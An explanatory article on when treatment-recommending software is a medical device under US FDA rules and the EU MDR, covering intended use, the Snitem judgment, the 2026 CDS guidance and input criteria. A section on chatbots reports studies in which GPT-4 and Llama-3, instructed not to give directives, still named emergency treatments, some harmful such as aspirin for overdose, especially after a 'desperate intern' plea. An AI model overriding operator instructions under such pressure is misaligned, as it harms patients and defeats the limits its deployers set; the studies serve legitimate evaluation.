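# When Software That Recommends Treatments Counts as a Medical Device

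## Recommendation software and what medical device status means

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician or patient information or suggestions for a decision about care. The term is loose. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the main guidance on the subject from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeats a list from a 2014 government report that includes computerised alerts and reminders, order sets (ready-made bundles of tests and treatments for a condition), diagnostic support and reference information. Some of these products are legally medical devices, like pacemakers and X-ray machines, while others are ordinary software. A developer has to know which kind it is making before selling it, and a hospital has good reason to ask before buying it.

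Three examples from the guidance show the range of this software. The simplest program lists the known interactions between several drugs that a clinician enters. A more complex one takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics of a patient with kidney failure from the medical record, compares them with practice guidelines, and lists the treatments that fit. The most complex takes a cancer patient's diagnosis and demographics, analyses reported outcomes in a database of clinical studies, and ranks the chemotherapy drugs that the FDA has approved for that cancer.

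The FDA places all three programs outside the device definition, so long as they meet certain conditions in the statute. A program much like the cancer one ranks depression treatments from a database of studies, but the FDA counts it as a device because the clinician cannot get the full study reports or see which studies best matched the patient. A program's sophistication and the seriousness of the disease are therefore poor guides to whether the program is a device.

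### The two definitions

The US definition is section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* as section 321(h) of title 21. A device is an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant, in vitro reagent" or similar article, including any component, part or accessory, that satisfies at least one of three conditions:

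- it appears in the official National Formulary or the United States Pharmacopeia, the reference works of drug standards;
- its intended use is the diagnosis of disease or other conditions, or the cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease;
- its intended effect is on the structure or a function of the body.

The article must also achieve its main purpose without chemical action in or on the body and without being metabolised, which excludes drugs. For decision support software, the second condition largely determines whether the product is a device. The list of articles does not include software, though the FDA has long regulated software under the list's general terms. The definition mentions software only in its closing sentence. Congress added that sentence later to remove any "software functions excluded pursuant to section 360j(o)" from the definition. Section 360j(o) is the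 codified number of section 520(o) of the Act, which contains the exclusion conditions mentioned above. A software function is one distinct thing that a product does, and US law judges each function separately.

The European Union defines a medical device in Article 2(1) of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Devices Regulation or MDR. The definition explicitly lists software alongside instruments, appliances, implants, reagents and materials. Any of these is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to serve at least one specific medical purpose in human beings. The first group of purposes is "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". The others cover injury and disability, the investigation or modification of the anatomy or of a bodily process, and information from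 the examination of specimens such as blood or tissue. As in the US, a product does not qualify if it works mainly by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means.

The EU and US definitions differ in two ways that matter for recommendation software. The EU text lists prediction and prognosis as medical purposes in their own right, while in the US a predictive tool qualifies only if it is used for diagnosis, treatment or prevention. The US definition also has a closing sentence that can exclude decision support software, which Article 2(1) of the EU text lacks.

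Both definitions depend on what the maker intends the product for. The MDR's term is intended purpose, which the European Union bases on what the maker says in the label, the instructions for use, the promotional and sales materials, and the clinical evaluation, which is the maker's assessment of the clinical data on its device. The US term is intended use. In the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, a maker's first step is to define that use, including the product's general purpose and the disease and patients it is for. A claim on a sales page can therefore matter as much as the code. A spreadsheet does not become a device when a hospital pharmacist uses it to work out a dose, since general-purpose software stays outside the MDR even in a healthcare setting. A company that sells a calculator for working out the same dose may be selling a device, even if the arithmetic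 is identical.

### What each status costs

The US sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* describes Class I as low to moderate risk, Class II as moderate to high and Class III as high. Class III is for devices that sustain or support life, are implants, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Devices in all three classes must follow general controls, the baseline rules. Class I devices usually need no FDA review before sale. Class II adds special controls and usually requires 510(k) clearance, for which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. Class III usually requires premarket approval, the most demanding route, in which the developer must prove with evidence about the product itself that it is safe and effective. Software of low to moderate risk that has no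 predecessor to compare it to can take a separate route called De Novo.

The EU sorts medical devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, by intended use and risk. A Luxembourg government page, santesecu.public.lu's *Medical devices*, lists medical software as an example of a device, alongside bandages and hearing aids. Rule 11 of the MDR sets the class of most medical software. Class I is the least demanding because the developer normally assesses its own compliance. Article 10 still requires manufacturers to run a risk management system, carry out a clinical evaluation, keep technical documentation, register, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark. They must also keep the paperwork for at least ten years after the last device goes on the market. From class IIa upwards, the developer must also satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the device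 before sale. Class III generally adds a clinical investigation, a study of the device in human subjects.

Developers of software outside the definition do not have to meet these requirements, though other laws may still apply. The EU definition, unlike the US one, has no exclusion for decision support, so the same treatment-ranking software may fall outside the US definition and still need a notified body's certificate in the EU.

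### How the rules reached their present form

Congress created the US exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. According to the FDA's summary, section 3060(a) of that Act removed certain medical software functions, including some decision support, from the device definition. The part that concerns recommendations, section 520(o)(1)(E), contains four criteria. Two cover what the software takes in, and two cover what it gives a health care professional (HCP) and whether the HCP can review the basis for it. An HCP is someone licensed, registered or certified to give health care. The FDA calls a function that meets all four criteria Non-Device CDS.

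The criteria are short and general, so much depended on how the FDA would read them. It published a final interpretation on 28 September 2022 (National Law Review, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, 2026). Industry disliked it intensely, and McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that it "set a dismal record for pushback". Some of the reasons are clear from *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026). Under the 2022 text, software was a device if it gave a clinician one recommendation instead of a list, or if it gave a risk score for a particular disease.

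On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that text, dropping both of the unpopular statements. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger thought it unusual to make revisions of this size without seeking public comment, and they asked whether the agency had to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. The FDA announced that it would not enforce device requirements for some software that gives single recommendations or risk scores, but it did not declare that such software meets the criteria.

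A corrected version, issued on 29 January, is now in force. The FDA describes the change as minor. It deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making (decisions so urgent that the HCP is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation) that no longer fitted the 6 January revision. Readers who rely on the 6 January text will rarely go wrong, but a 2023 vendor white paper or law firm memo may well mislead them, especially about software that recommends a single option.

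The EU still uses the 2017 definition of a medical device. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, the amendments that took effect on 19 July 2026 lengthen the lists of exemptions for implantable and class III devices. These changes matter little to the maker of a treatment-ranking tool. A wider revision of the MDR is still a proposal, and the European Parliament aims to vote on its position early in 2027, according to a June 2026 progress report from the Council of the European Union.

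### Statute, guidance and enforcement discretion

A vendor who tells a hospital that its product is "not regulated by the FDA" could mean several things, some of which are likely to stay true longer than others.

Under the statute, a software function that meets the four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) is not a device, and the FDA cannot make it one by changing its policy. However, the FDA notes that this exclusion does not cover software that meets the statutory test for Class III. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also bring a function back under device law by issuing a final order, after notice and a comment period, if the Secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

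FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets the statute. The 2026 document carries the standard notice that it "is not binding on FDA or the public", and it uses "should" to mark recommendations. A developer may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. In practice most developers follow the guidance, since it is the best available indication of how the agency will treat them. But guidance can change quickly. The FDA issued two versions of this document within a month, while the statute's four criteria have stood since 2016.

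Enforcement discretion is weaker still, because the product is legally a device and the FDA has only stated that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against it. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA applies this policy where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Other versions of the program might look much the same on a ward but have a different legal status. If it offered a list of suitable antibiotics and met the other criteria, it would not be a device. If it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would be a device that the FDA does intend to oversee.

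Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear why the FDA chose discretion over a broader reading of the criteria. They considered the outcome the same for developers, except that the FDA can withdraw its discretion if it sees the need. That difference seems large for anyone planning several years ahead. If the FDA withdrew its discretion, a company that relied on it would be selling a device without whatever clearance its class requires, and its customers would be using that device, even though the software hadn't changed. A hospital told that software is "not regulated" should therefore ask whether the vendor is relying on the exclusion or on the FDA's discretion.

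### The order of the questions

Anyone classifying a product can start with what the maker claims each function is for. If no function has a medical purpose, the product is not a medical device. Inputs come next, because in US law a function that analyses a medical image or certain kinds of signal remains a device even if its advice is modest. Outputs come third, since a list of options and a single directive can lead to different classifications. The last consideration is who will use the software. The US exclusion applies only to software for healthcare professionals, so the same recommendation addressed to a patient makes the function a device, whereas the European Union counts both professionals and lay people as users. Only a device has a risk class, which determines most of its developer's duties.

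## Finding the intended purpose of each function

Device law applies to each function of a product separately, so classification begins with listing the functions. *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), the FDA's guidance on products that mix regulated and unregulated features, treats storing, transferring and analysing data as three functions of a piece of software, even if the user sees a single screen.

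Suppose a company sells hospitals a prescribing tool with four functions. The tool keeps each patient's medication history, displays the official label of any drug, checks a planned prescription against the patient's other drugs and kidney function, and ranks alternative treatments. For each function, the company should write down who will use it, for which patients and for what decision. It should base this on the product rather than the brochure, because features that the sales team never mentions also have a purpose.

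Determining the intended purpose of each function is harder than listing the functions. In the EU, nearly all the evidence comes from the manufacturer's own description, while the FDA can consider a much wider range of evidence.

### Evidence of intended use in the US

In the US, section 801.4 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Meaning of intended uses*) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. "Objective" means that the FDA infers intent from outward evidence and does not have to prove what anyone at the company privately had in mind. The evidence can be anything the company or its representatives express in labels, advertising or conversation, such as a salesperson's answer at a hospital demonstration. It can also be the product's design or composition, including a screen that asks for a tumour's mutations,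 or the circumstances in which the company distributes the product.

The FDA may also infer intent where a company knows that people use its product for a purpose that appears in neither the label nor the advertising. An exception protects a company when the only evidence of intent is its knowledge that health care providers use its device in an unapproved way. But the exception covers only devices that the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, or that are exempt from premarket notification. A software company that has not gone to the FDA because it thinks its product is not a device cannot easily rely on it. The exception also does not cover known use by patients.

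The reference to design or composition dates from 2021. *FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021), by the law firm Sidley, lists other evidence that can matter, including directions to the sales force, internal documents, well-known uses and abuses of the product, and claims the company never made public. Another firm, AGG (2021), quoted the FDA as saying at the time that it "may look to any relevant source of evidence".

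The evidence the agency considers depends partly on timing. According to the FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017), reviewers of a new device usually take its intended use from the company's submission, especially the draft labelling. Once the device is on the market, the agency considers a wider range of evidence. A company that never files a submission has no reviewed labelling to cite, so it will probably face only the wider inquiry.

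Intended use can also change after the first sale. Under section 801.4, a distributor or seller who intends a product for new uses must supply labelling for those uses. For example, a reseller that offers a general document summariser to oncologists as a treatment adviser gives it a new intended use, even if the code is unchanged.

### The EU definition and the Snitem judgment

Under Article 2(12) of the MDR, the intended purpose comes from the manufacturer's material, including the label and the clinical evaluation. The article does not mention design, internal documents or customers' known habits. The manufacturer must still be consistent. If it writes in its clinical evaluation that the software only organises records, but tells hospitals that the software finds the right drug, it will struggle to defend the narrower claim.

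The Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of representatives of the member states, asks for an unambiguous purpose statement that covers every feature with a medical purpose (*Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software*, 2025). It adds that clinical evidence must support any medical claim, and that the risk of harm from software has no bearing on whether the software is a device.

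The group's guidance is not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation. It did so for prescribing software in *Snitem and Philips France* (C-329/16). Minssen, Mimler and Mak, in *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device*, treat the case as the Court's first decision on the question.

Philips France sold a program called Intellispace Critical Care and Anesthesia (ICCA) for use in anaesthesia and resuscitation. It used a patient's data to help the doctor detect side effects, drug interactions and excessive doses, according to Agence Europe's *Advocate General says medical prescription assistance software are medical devices*. A French decree of 2014 required all such software to obtain a national certificate, under a scheme that covered the display of drug prices as well as safety. Philips and Snitem, a trade association,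 asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to annul the relevant parts of the decree. They argued that a member state could not require further certification for software that already carried a CE mark. The industry therefore wanted its software to count as a medical device. The French government argued that ICCA was not one, according to Arnold & Porter's *Advocate General Endorses MEDDEV Guidance on Classification of Software Programmes* (2017).

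The Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice whether prescribing software is a medical device if at least one of its functions uses patient-specific data to help the doctor prescribe, even though the software does not act in or on the human body. In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, the Court held that such software is a medical device in respect of that function.

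The Court examined purpose first. The purpose that the manufacturer defines must be specifically medical, so use in a medical setting is not enough. Software meets that test if it compares a patient's data with the drugs that the doctor is considering and automatically produces an analysis of contraindications, interactions and doses. The Court excluded software that only archives, collects and transmits data, as well as software that only names a drug's generic equivalent or only repeats the contraindications in the drug manufacturer's instructions. In the imaginary prescribing tool, the prescription check would therefore fall within the definition and the label viewer outside it, even though both may use the same facts about a drug.

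The Court then addressed the French court's doubt about whether a device must act directly on the human body. The definition excludes products that work as drugs do, but the Court found nothing in it that requires direct action. When the EU legislature added software to the definition in 2007, it focused on the software's purpose, not on how its effects reach the patient. Requiring direct action would also have excluded much of the software that the legislature meant to include. An overdose warning, for example, affects the patient only through what the doctor then prescribes.

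As a result, Philips needed a CE mark for the function but, once it had one, no further national certificate. The Court was interpreting the directive that preceded the MDR, but the MDR definition has the same structure, and lawyers still rely on the case. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* cites it to support the claim that intended purpose remains the decisive criterion.

### Products with mixed functions

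The Court's answer covered one function, and it dealt with the rest of the product separately. When only some of a product's software modules meet the device definition, only those modules need a CE mark, and the manufacturer must identify them. The Medical Device Coordination Group now expects each module to have a clear intended purpose, and the modules together to fit the purpose that the manufacturer declares for the product. It also expects the manufacturer to explain and justify any dependence between modules. Sobande (2025), who reviewed the revised guidance for a regulatory consultancy, considered this a clarification and not a change of substance.

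Section 520(o)(2) of the US statute leads to a similar result. The FDA may not regulate a non-device software function as a device just because it shares a product with a device function, but the agency may examine how the non-device function affects the device function. The FDA applies the same approach to hardware, and to functions that are legally devices but need no premarket review or fall under enforcement discretion. It calls all of these "other functions".

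The developer has to work out whether each "other function" affects the safety or effectiveness of the device function, and if so, whether the effect could be harmful. Warning signs include shared code, a shared output screen, and data that one function supplies for a critical calculation in another. In one FDA example, a phone app detects skin cancer from photographs. A poor photograph can lead to a missed cancer, so the developer has to show that the phone's camera is good enough, even though the FDA does not review the camera itself.

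The medication history in the prescribing tool has the same role as the camera. It is ordinary storage, but if the ranking function reads from it, one missing drug could put a dangerous treatment at the top of the list. The company should analyse that failure and describe it in its submission to the FDA. The company can leave harmless functions out of the submission, but it must still record its assessment of them. The FDA recommends separating the functions as far as possible in code and data, which makes the device function easier to review on its own.

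The functions remain linked after the product goes on sale. An update to the medication history might require a new submission if it could significantly affect the ranking. If a patient dies or suffers serious injury and the company cannot tell which function contributed, it may still have to report the event.

The FDA acknowledges that, under this policy, a cleared or approved product may contain features the agency never assessed. A hospital told that a product "has FDA clearance" should therefore ask which functions the clearance covers.

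### Chatbots whose makers disclaim medical use

A general-purpose chatbot is hard to divide into functions because it has one text box and its large language model will attempt almost any request. Most makers state that their models are not for medical advice, and Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave this as the reason the FDA does not regulate them. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, their study in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested whether two of the models would still produce the kind of advice that would make decision support software a device.

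The team used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. It told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office without FDA authorisation, and that it must therefore support a professional's judgement without giving specific directives, especially in emergencies. The team then asked for preventive care advice about an imaginary patient, followed by help with one of five emergencies (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). Finally, it sent a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. It ran every scenario five times, then added 48 examples of device and non-device software, copied from the FDA's guidance, to the instructions and ran everything again.

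The team judged the following shares of the final answers to be device-like, meaning that they named a specific diagnosis or treatment for the emergency:

| Request | Instructions | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Rules, with or without examples | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | Rules only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency | Rules and 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | Rules only | 80% | 36% |
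| Intern's plea | Rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

Each emergency and intern figure is based on only 25 answers, but the instructions clearly failed. The FDA's own examples did not change the overall rate of device-like answers in emergencies, and after the intern's plea Llama-3 gave such answers more often with the examples than without them. Some of its preventive care answers also began as device-like advice, which the model then replaced with a refusal.

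Weissman and colleagues considered all the recommendations clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their own list of selected answers, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat anaphylaxis or opioid overdose, and it can worsen a bleeding stroke.

The study does not establish that GPT-4 is a medical device. The team defined "device-like" by the model's output, regardless of whether its maker intended or permitted that use, and listed this as a limitation. The team also judged the answers against the FDA's 2022 guidance, which the agency has since replaced. The clinical role came from the researchers' prompt, not from OpenAI or Meta. A company that sold doctors' offices a chatbot with that prompt built in would be stating its own medical purpose, regardless of the original maker's disclaimer. A hospital that built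 one for itself would raise separate questions.

A larger audit, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), gave the models no such role. The researchers wrote 19 cases, nearly all of them mental health conditions, with three versions of each, told by a clinician, a family member and the patient. They asked 41 models five questions about each version, three times each, and collected 35,055 answers. The models named almost half a million interventions and recommended 85% of them outright. They advised seeing a professional in 85% of answers, but stated in only 11% that they were not doctors or not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one models included such a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%.

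The advice also depended on who seemed to be asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug with FDA approval for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what to do for the disorder, the models recommended the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. When they mentioned the drug, they gave a dose in 70 of 240 cases for clinicians, compared with 4 of 265 for patients and families. Anyone writing an intended purpose from this behaviour would need a different one for each way of phrasing the question.

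Flathers and colleagues did not test the answers against the FDA's criteria, and we can learn little from their cases about other branches of medicine. They also used the models through developers' programming interfaces, so they would not have seen any standing notice that a consumer app displays.

Earlier work suggests that warnings in the answers themselves had been declining for years. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure is a weak baseline because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 11% that Flathers and colleagues found in 2026 may not mean that disclaimers have returned, since they used different questions and a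 different counting method. In both studies, most medical answers had no such disclaimer.

### Judging by claims or by behaviour

The main argument for relying on the maker's claims is predictability. A developer can read its own label before launch, but it cannot foresee everything users will type. The EU legislature took the same view in 2007 when it kept general-purpose software outside the definition of a medical device. Authorising software by its behaviour would also be awkward, because the FDA authorises a device for a specific use. A chatbot judged by its answers might need authorisation for every disease it can discuss. Weissman and colleagues raised the possibility of a new route for "generalized" decision support, but they conceded that nobody knows the best way to assess the safety and effectiveness of something so broad. The FDA has since published a discussion paper on generative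 AI, in 2026.

Two products built on similar technology show how much the maker's stated purpose can matter. Prof Valmed, a decision support tool that uses ChatGPT 4.0 to search a curated database of guidelines and literature, received a CE mark as a class IIb device in 2025, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. Its maker offers it for clinical decisions. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* notes that the consumer version has no CE mark as a medical device.

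Some would judge a function's purpose by its behaviour, because patients receive the same advice whatever the terms of use. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile apply this argument to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service draws on health records that users upload, and OpenAI promises that it will help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI also states in its announcement that the service "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Martin and Peile reply that the FDA can also consider the product's design and what the maker knows about its actual use. They argue that if OpenAI knows people will ask about a lingering cough and builds nothing to stop them, the missing guardrail is itself a design choice.

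Section 801.4 gives Martin and Peile's argument a good deal of support, since it expressly allows both kinds of evidence. Their argument is also stronger for ChatGPT Health than for an ordinary chatbot, because a service that takes in medical records is plainly built around health. But the regulation lists what *may* show intent, and an absent guardrail is weaker evidence than an advertisement. They also write that the FDA should be obliged to act, but that is a policy proposal, not a reading of section 801.4.

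It is also unclear whether the public benefits from such advice. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* describes a trial in which members of the public used chatbots to work through medical scenarios. Participants identified relevant conditions in about a third of cases and the right course of action in less than 44%. They did no better than a control group that could use any other resource, such as an ordinary internet search. The researchers concluded that the models were not ready to give the public medical advice.

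In the EU, the argument from behaviour is weaker because Article 2(12) limits intended purpose to what the manufacturer supplies. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law uses intended purpose to separate informing a clinical decision from driving one, while the practical influence of AI is behavioural. A European regulator who wanted to bring a health chatbot under the device rules would do better to start with its sales pages. An invitation to upload blood results and learn what they mean for treatment is a promotional statement, even if a disclaimer appears further down the page.

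A disclaimer fails in much the same way for more conventional software. The company behind the prescribing tool could print "for information only" under its ranked list of drugs. But if the tool asks for the patient's laboratory results before it produces the list, the design is evidence that the tool is intended for treatment. A case study on the website about a doctor who changed a prescription because of the ranking is also evidence, as is a sales script that promises fewer prescribing errors. Under section 801.4, the disclaimer is one expression of intent, which the FDA can weigh against all the others. A company that means its disclaimer has to remove the ranking or the patient data, and change the sales script. If the product contains a language model, the company also has to test the model's answers, because an instruction to avoid medical directives may not work.

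## US tests of what the software takes in

The first two of the four US criteria for Non-Device CDS concern the software's inputs. Criterion 1 identifies the inputs that keep a function a device, and Criterion 2 describes the information that a non-device function may use. The FDA's January 2026 guidance, the version now in force, explains how the agency interprets both. Innolitics, a consultancy, transcribes it in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

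In practice, the inputs that Criterion 1 rules out are nearly the same as those that fall outside Criterion 2. The guidance ends with 32 examples of functions that remain devices, and the same 23 fail both criteria. Criterion 2 matters separately when the software draws on medical knowledge of doubtful quality.

### Images, signals and patterns

A function fails Criterion 1 if its maker intends it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal or a pattern. The FDA interprets "medical image", "signal" and "pattern" broadly.

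Medical images include CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound and MRI, and photographs of skin and of tissue under a microscope. An ordinary picture also counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose. At an FDA webinar in October 2022, an official gave the example of a smartphone photograph of a mole that software checks for cancer.

Signals come from in vitro diagnostics (IVDs) and signal acquisition systems. An IVD tests blood, tissue or another specimen outside the body. Its signal is the electrical or optical response that the instrument produces before software turns it into a result. A signal acquisition system measures something about the body for a medical purpose. For example, the leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG) pick up the heart's electrical activity.

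A pattern is a series of repeated or successive measurements. The FDA's examples are ECG waveforms, genetic sequences, and blood sugar readings from a continuous glucose monitor.

The FDA also interprets "analysis" broadly, to include measuring a nodule on a scan, sharpening the picture, and any assessment of what an image, signal or pattern means for the patient.

Whether software meets Criterion 1 depends largely on whether it interprets a raw signal or image itself or uses a result that already exists. A program that converts an instrument's optical response into a potassium level fails the criterion, but a program that finds "potassium 4.0 mmol/L" in the medical record does not. Software may use a radiologist's report but not the scan, and a doctor's note of an abnormal heart rhythm but not the ECG trace. It may also use the summary output of a legally marketed program that reads scans.

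Lawyers found this distinction unclear when the FDA introduced it. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, a law firm's commentary on the 2022 text, raised the question of when exempt software may analyse data that came from a device. The FDA generally treats a device's results as medical information if Criterion 1 is met and the software uses them consistently with the device's FDA-required labelling. A blood pressure reading from a legally marketed monitor is a simple example. A result may not count if the software uses it for something outside the test's authorised purpose.

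### When repeated measurements become a pattern

One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between them, and leaves developers to find their place on it from examples:

| Input | Criterion 1 |
|---|---|
| One laboratory blood glucose result | Met |
| Average number of steps walked per day | Met |
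| Daily blood chemistry results of a hospital patient | Met |
| Daily heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure from a wearable product | Met, though the software in the example fails Criteria 3 and 4 |
| Successive readings of troponin, a protein from damaged heart muscle, over 24 hours | Failed |
| Hourly heart rate and pulse oximetry (blood oxygen) readings | Failed |
| Glucose monitor readings every 30 minutes | Failed |
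| Five successive intervals between heartbeats | Failed |

In these examples, the inputs that meet the criterion are the ones that arrive at most once a day. This cutoff is a useful first guess for a developer, but the FDA has not adopted it as a rule. Where the readings are stored makes no difference. The FDA treats the hourly oximetry readings as a pattern even if they come from the patient's electronic record, where a nurse could look up each one as a plain number.

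The 2026 guidance adds that "discrete, episodic, or intermittent point-in-time physiological measurements" generally do not form a pattern by themselves. The FDA's example is routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters, so a program that compares a patient's blood pressure at six clinic visits seems not to use a pattern. A program that uses the vital signs a ward nurse records every four hours is harder to classify, because those measurements are intermittent and routine but are repeated at intervals much closer to an hour than to a month.

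A participant at the 2022 webinar asked when single results become a pattern. Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the FDA's digital health centre, replied that the agency had set no single cutoff because diseases and circumstances vary. He suggested thinking of a hallway conversation between clinicians, in which one might well mention that a patient's blood pressure is rising but would be less likely to go through hundreds or thousands of readings.

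The rule of thumb does not fit all the FDA's examples. Doctors who suspect a heart attack routinely discuss whether a patient's troponin is rising, and they need only a few readings to do so. Yet the FDA treats successive readings as a pattern. A developer with a borderline input would do better to ask the agency. At an industry town hall on 11 March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials recommended either a 513(g) request, to find out whether a product is a device, or a Q-Submission, to open a discussion with reviewers.

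### Why genetic variant files count as patterns

A modern sequencing machine reads DNA by detecting light from fluorescent tags. Software turns the light into the letters of the genetic code, assembles them into sequences and compares these with a reference sequence. It can then produce a variant call format (VCF) file, a long table of the places where the patient's DNA differs from the reference.

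The FDA treats the sequences and the table as patterns because both derive from the fluorescent signal. A shorter table listing only variants with a known link to disease is still a pattern. The law firm Covington (2022) singled out this treatment of variant files in its review of the 2022 guidance, and the 2026 text keeps it.

A potassium level also starts as a signal but becomes medical information once the laboratory reports it, so derivation from a signal can't be the whole explanation. The difference probably lies in how much interpretation remains. A potassium level is one number with a familiar meaning, whereas a variant file may list thousands of differences, most of them harmless, and a person or program still has to work out which ones matter. At the 2022 webinar, FDA officials described medical information as information that the intended user relies on to make decisions about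 a patient. Many oncologists choose a drug from a report that names a mutation, but few choose one by reading a variant file.

### Medical information and its sources

Criterion 2 requires that the function display, analyse or print "medical information about a patient or other medical information". The FDA interprets "medical information about a patient" to include demographic details, symptoms, discharge summaries and certain test results, and more generally any information that clinicians use in a patient's care or that relates to that care.

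"Other medical information" is the general knowledge that the software applies to those facts. The statute gives clinical studies and practice guidelines as examples, and the FDA adds textbooks, government recommendations and the approved labelling of drugs and devices. The FDA also accepts other information if it is similarly "independently verified and validated as accurate, reliable, not omitting material information" and is supported by evidence.

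This condition is demanding if a developer takes each part seriously. A database entry that accurately reports how many patients improved on a drug but leaves out the deaths in the same trial omits material information. A fact that only the developer has checked may not count as "independently" verified, though the FDA does not specify who must do the checking or how. The comparison with peer-reviewed studies and guidelines suggests that an expert outside the company should have examined the information. Software that gathers facts from many databases has to meet the condition for all of them, which is much harder than meeting it for one set of guidelines.

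The 2026 text adds a second expression, "well-understood and accepted sources". In a footnote, the FDA explains that such sources generally reflect knowledge and practices widely recognised by the medical or scientific community and supported by scientific evidence. It lists peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and authoritative consensus documents, as well as textbooks and reference works from accredited medical institutions, government agencies and professional organisations.

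The definition is somewhat unclear about new findings. A result published in a single journal article is in the peer-reviewed literature, but the medical community may not yet widely recognise it. A cautious developer would not base a recommendation on that article alone.

Strictly, the verification and validation requirement applies to the medical knowledge in the software, while the accepted sources requirement applies to the link between a fact about the patient and that patient's care. For example, a developer who uses an unusual blood marker needs accepted sources to show that the marker is relevant.

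However, the FDA does not consistently separate the two expressions. One of its examples is a program that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis from clinical guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this program, but it does intend to oversee a version that uses information nobody can verify and validate as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources". According to the FDA slides for the March town hall, that version fails only Criterion 2. Developers can therefore expect the FDA to apply both expressions to all the information a recommendation is based on.

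Acceptance also depends on the use, so a data source accepted in one branch of medicine can fail the test in another. For example, the FDA would oversee a program that predicts survival after a lung transplant from data sources that are not well understood and accepted "for the stated clinical use".

In a note on software that recommends drugs in line with their labelling, the FDA also asks developers to keep the information up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to reach the latest version. For drug interaction alerts, it suggests a direct link to a trusted source such as DailyMed, a public collection of drug labels.

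### Two programs for choosing a lung cancer drug

The guidance contains two programs that show how the input alone can decide the outcome. Both match approved drugs to genetic mutations.

The first function identifies treatments for patients with non-small cell lung cancer. Some of these tumours have mutations in the gene for the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), a protein that helps to control cell growth, and certain drugs work against tumours with particular EGFR mutations. An HCP enters the specific mutation found by an FDA-authorised EGFR test, and the software identifies the approved treatments whose labelling calls for that test. This function meets the first three criteria, so it is not a device if it also meets Criterion 4, which requires that the HCP can review the basis for the recommendation.

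The second program reads a VCF file from a sequencing machine and recommends approved treatments based on the variants in it. This function is a device solely because of its input. It fails Criterion 1 because it analyses a pattern, and Criterion 2 because the file is not medical information. At the 2022 webinar, Jessica Paulsen of the FDA confirmed that it meets Criterion 3, since it offers recommendations to a healthcare professional.

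The two programs could recommend the same drug for the same patient. In the EGFR example, though, the laboratory has already reported a result from an FDA-authorised test for the mutation, and the software only has to look up which drugs match that result. The VCF program has to find the relevant mutation among all the others. If it picks the wrong one, the oncologist may have no separate test result to reveal the mistake.

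Using genetic information therefore does not by itself make software a device. In another of the FDA's non-device examples, the software takes a patient's BRCA1 status (whether she carries a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer), family history and earlier mammogram results from her medical record. It then suggests that the HCP consider more frequent mammograms or an additional ultrasound. The example also implies that a program may collect a finished result from the record without anyone typing it in.

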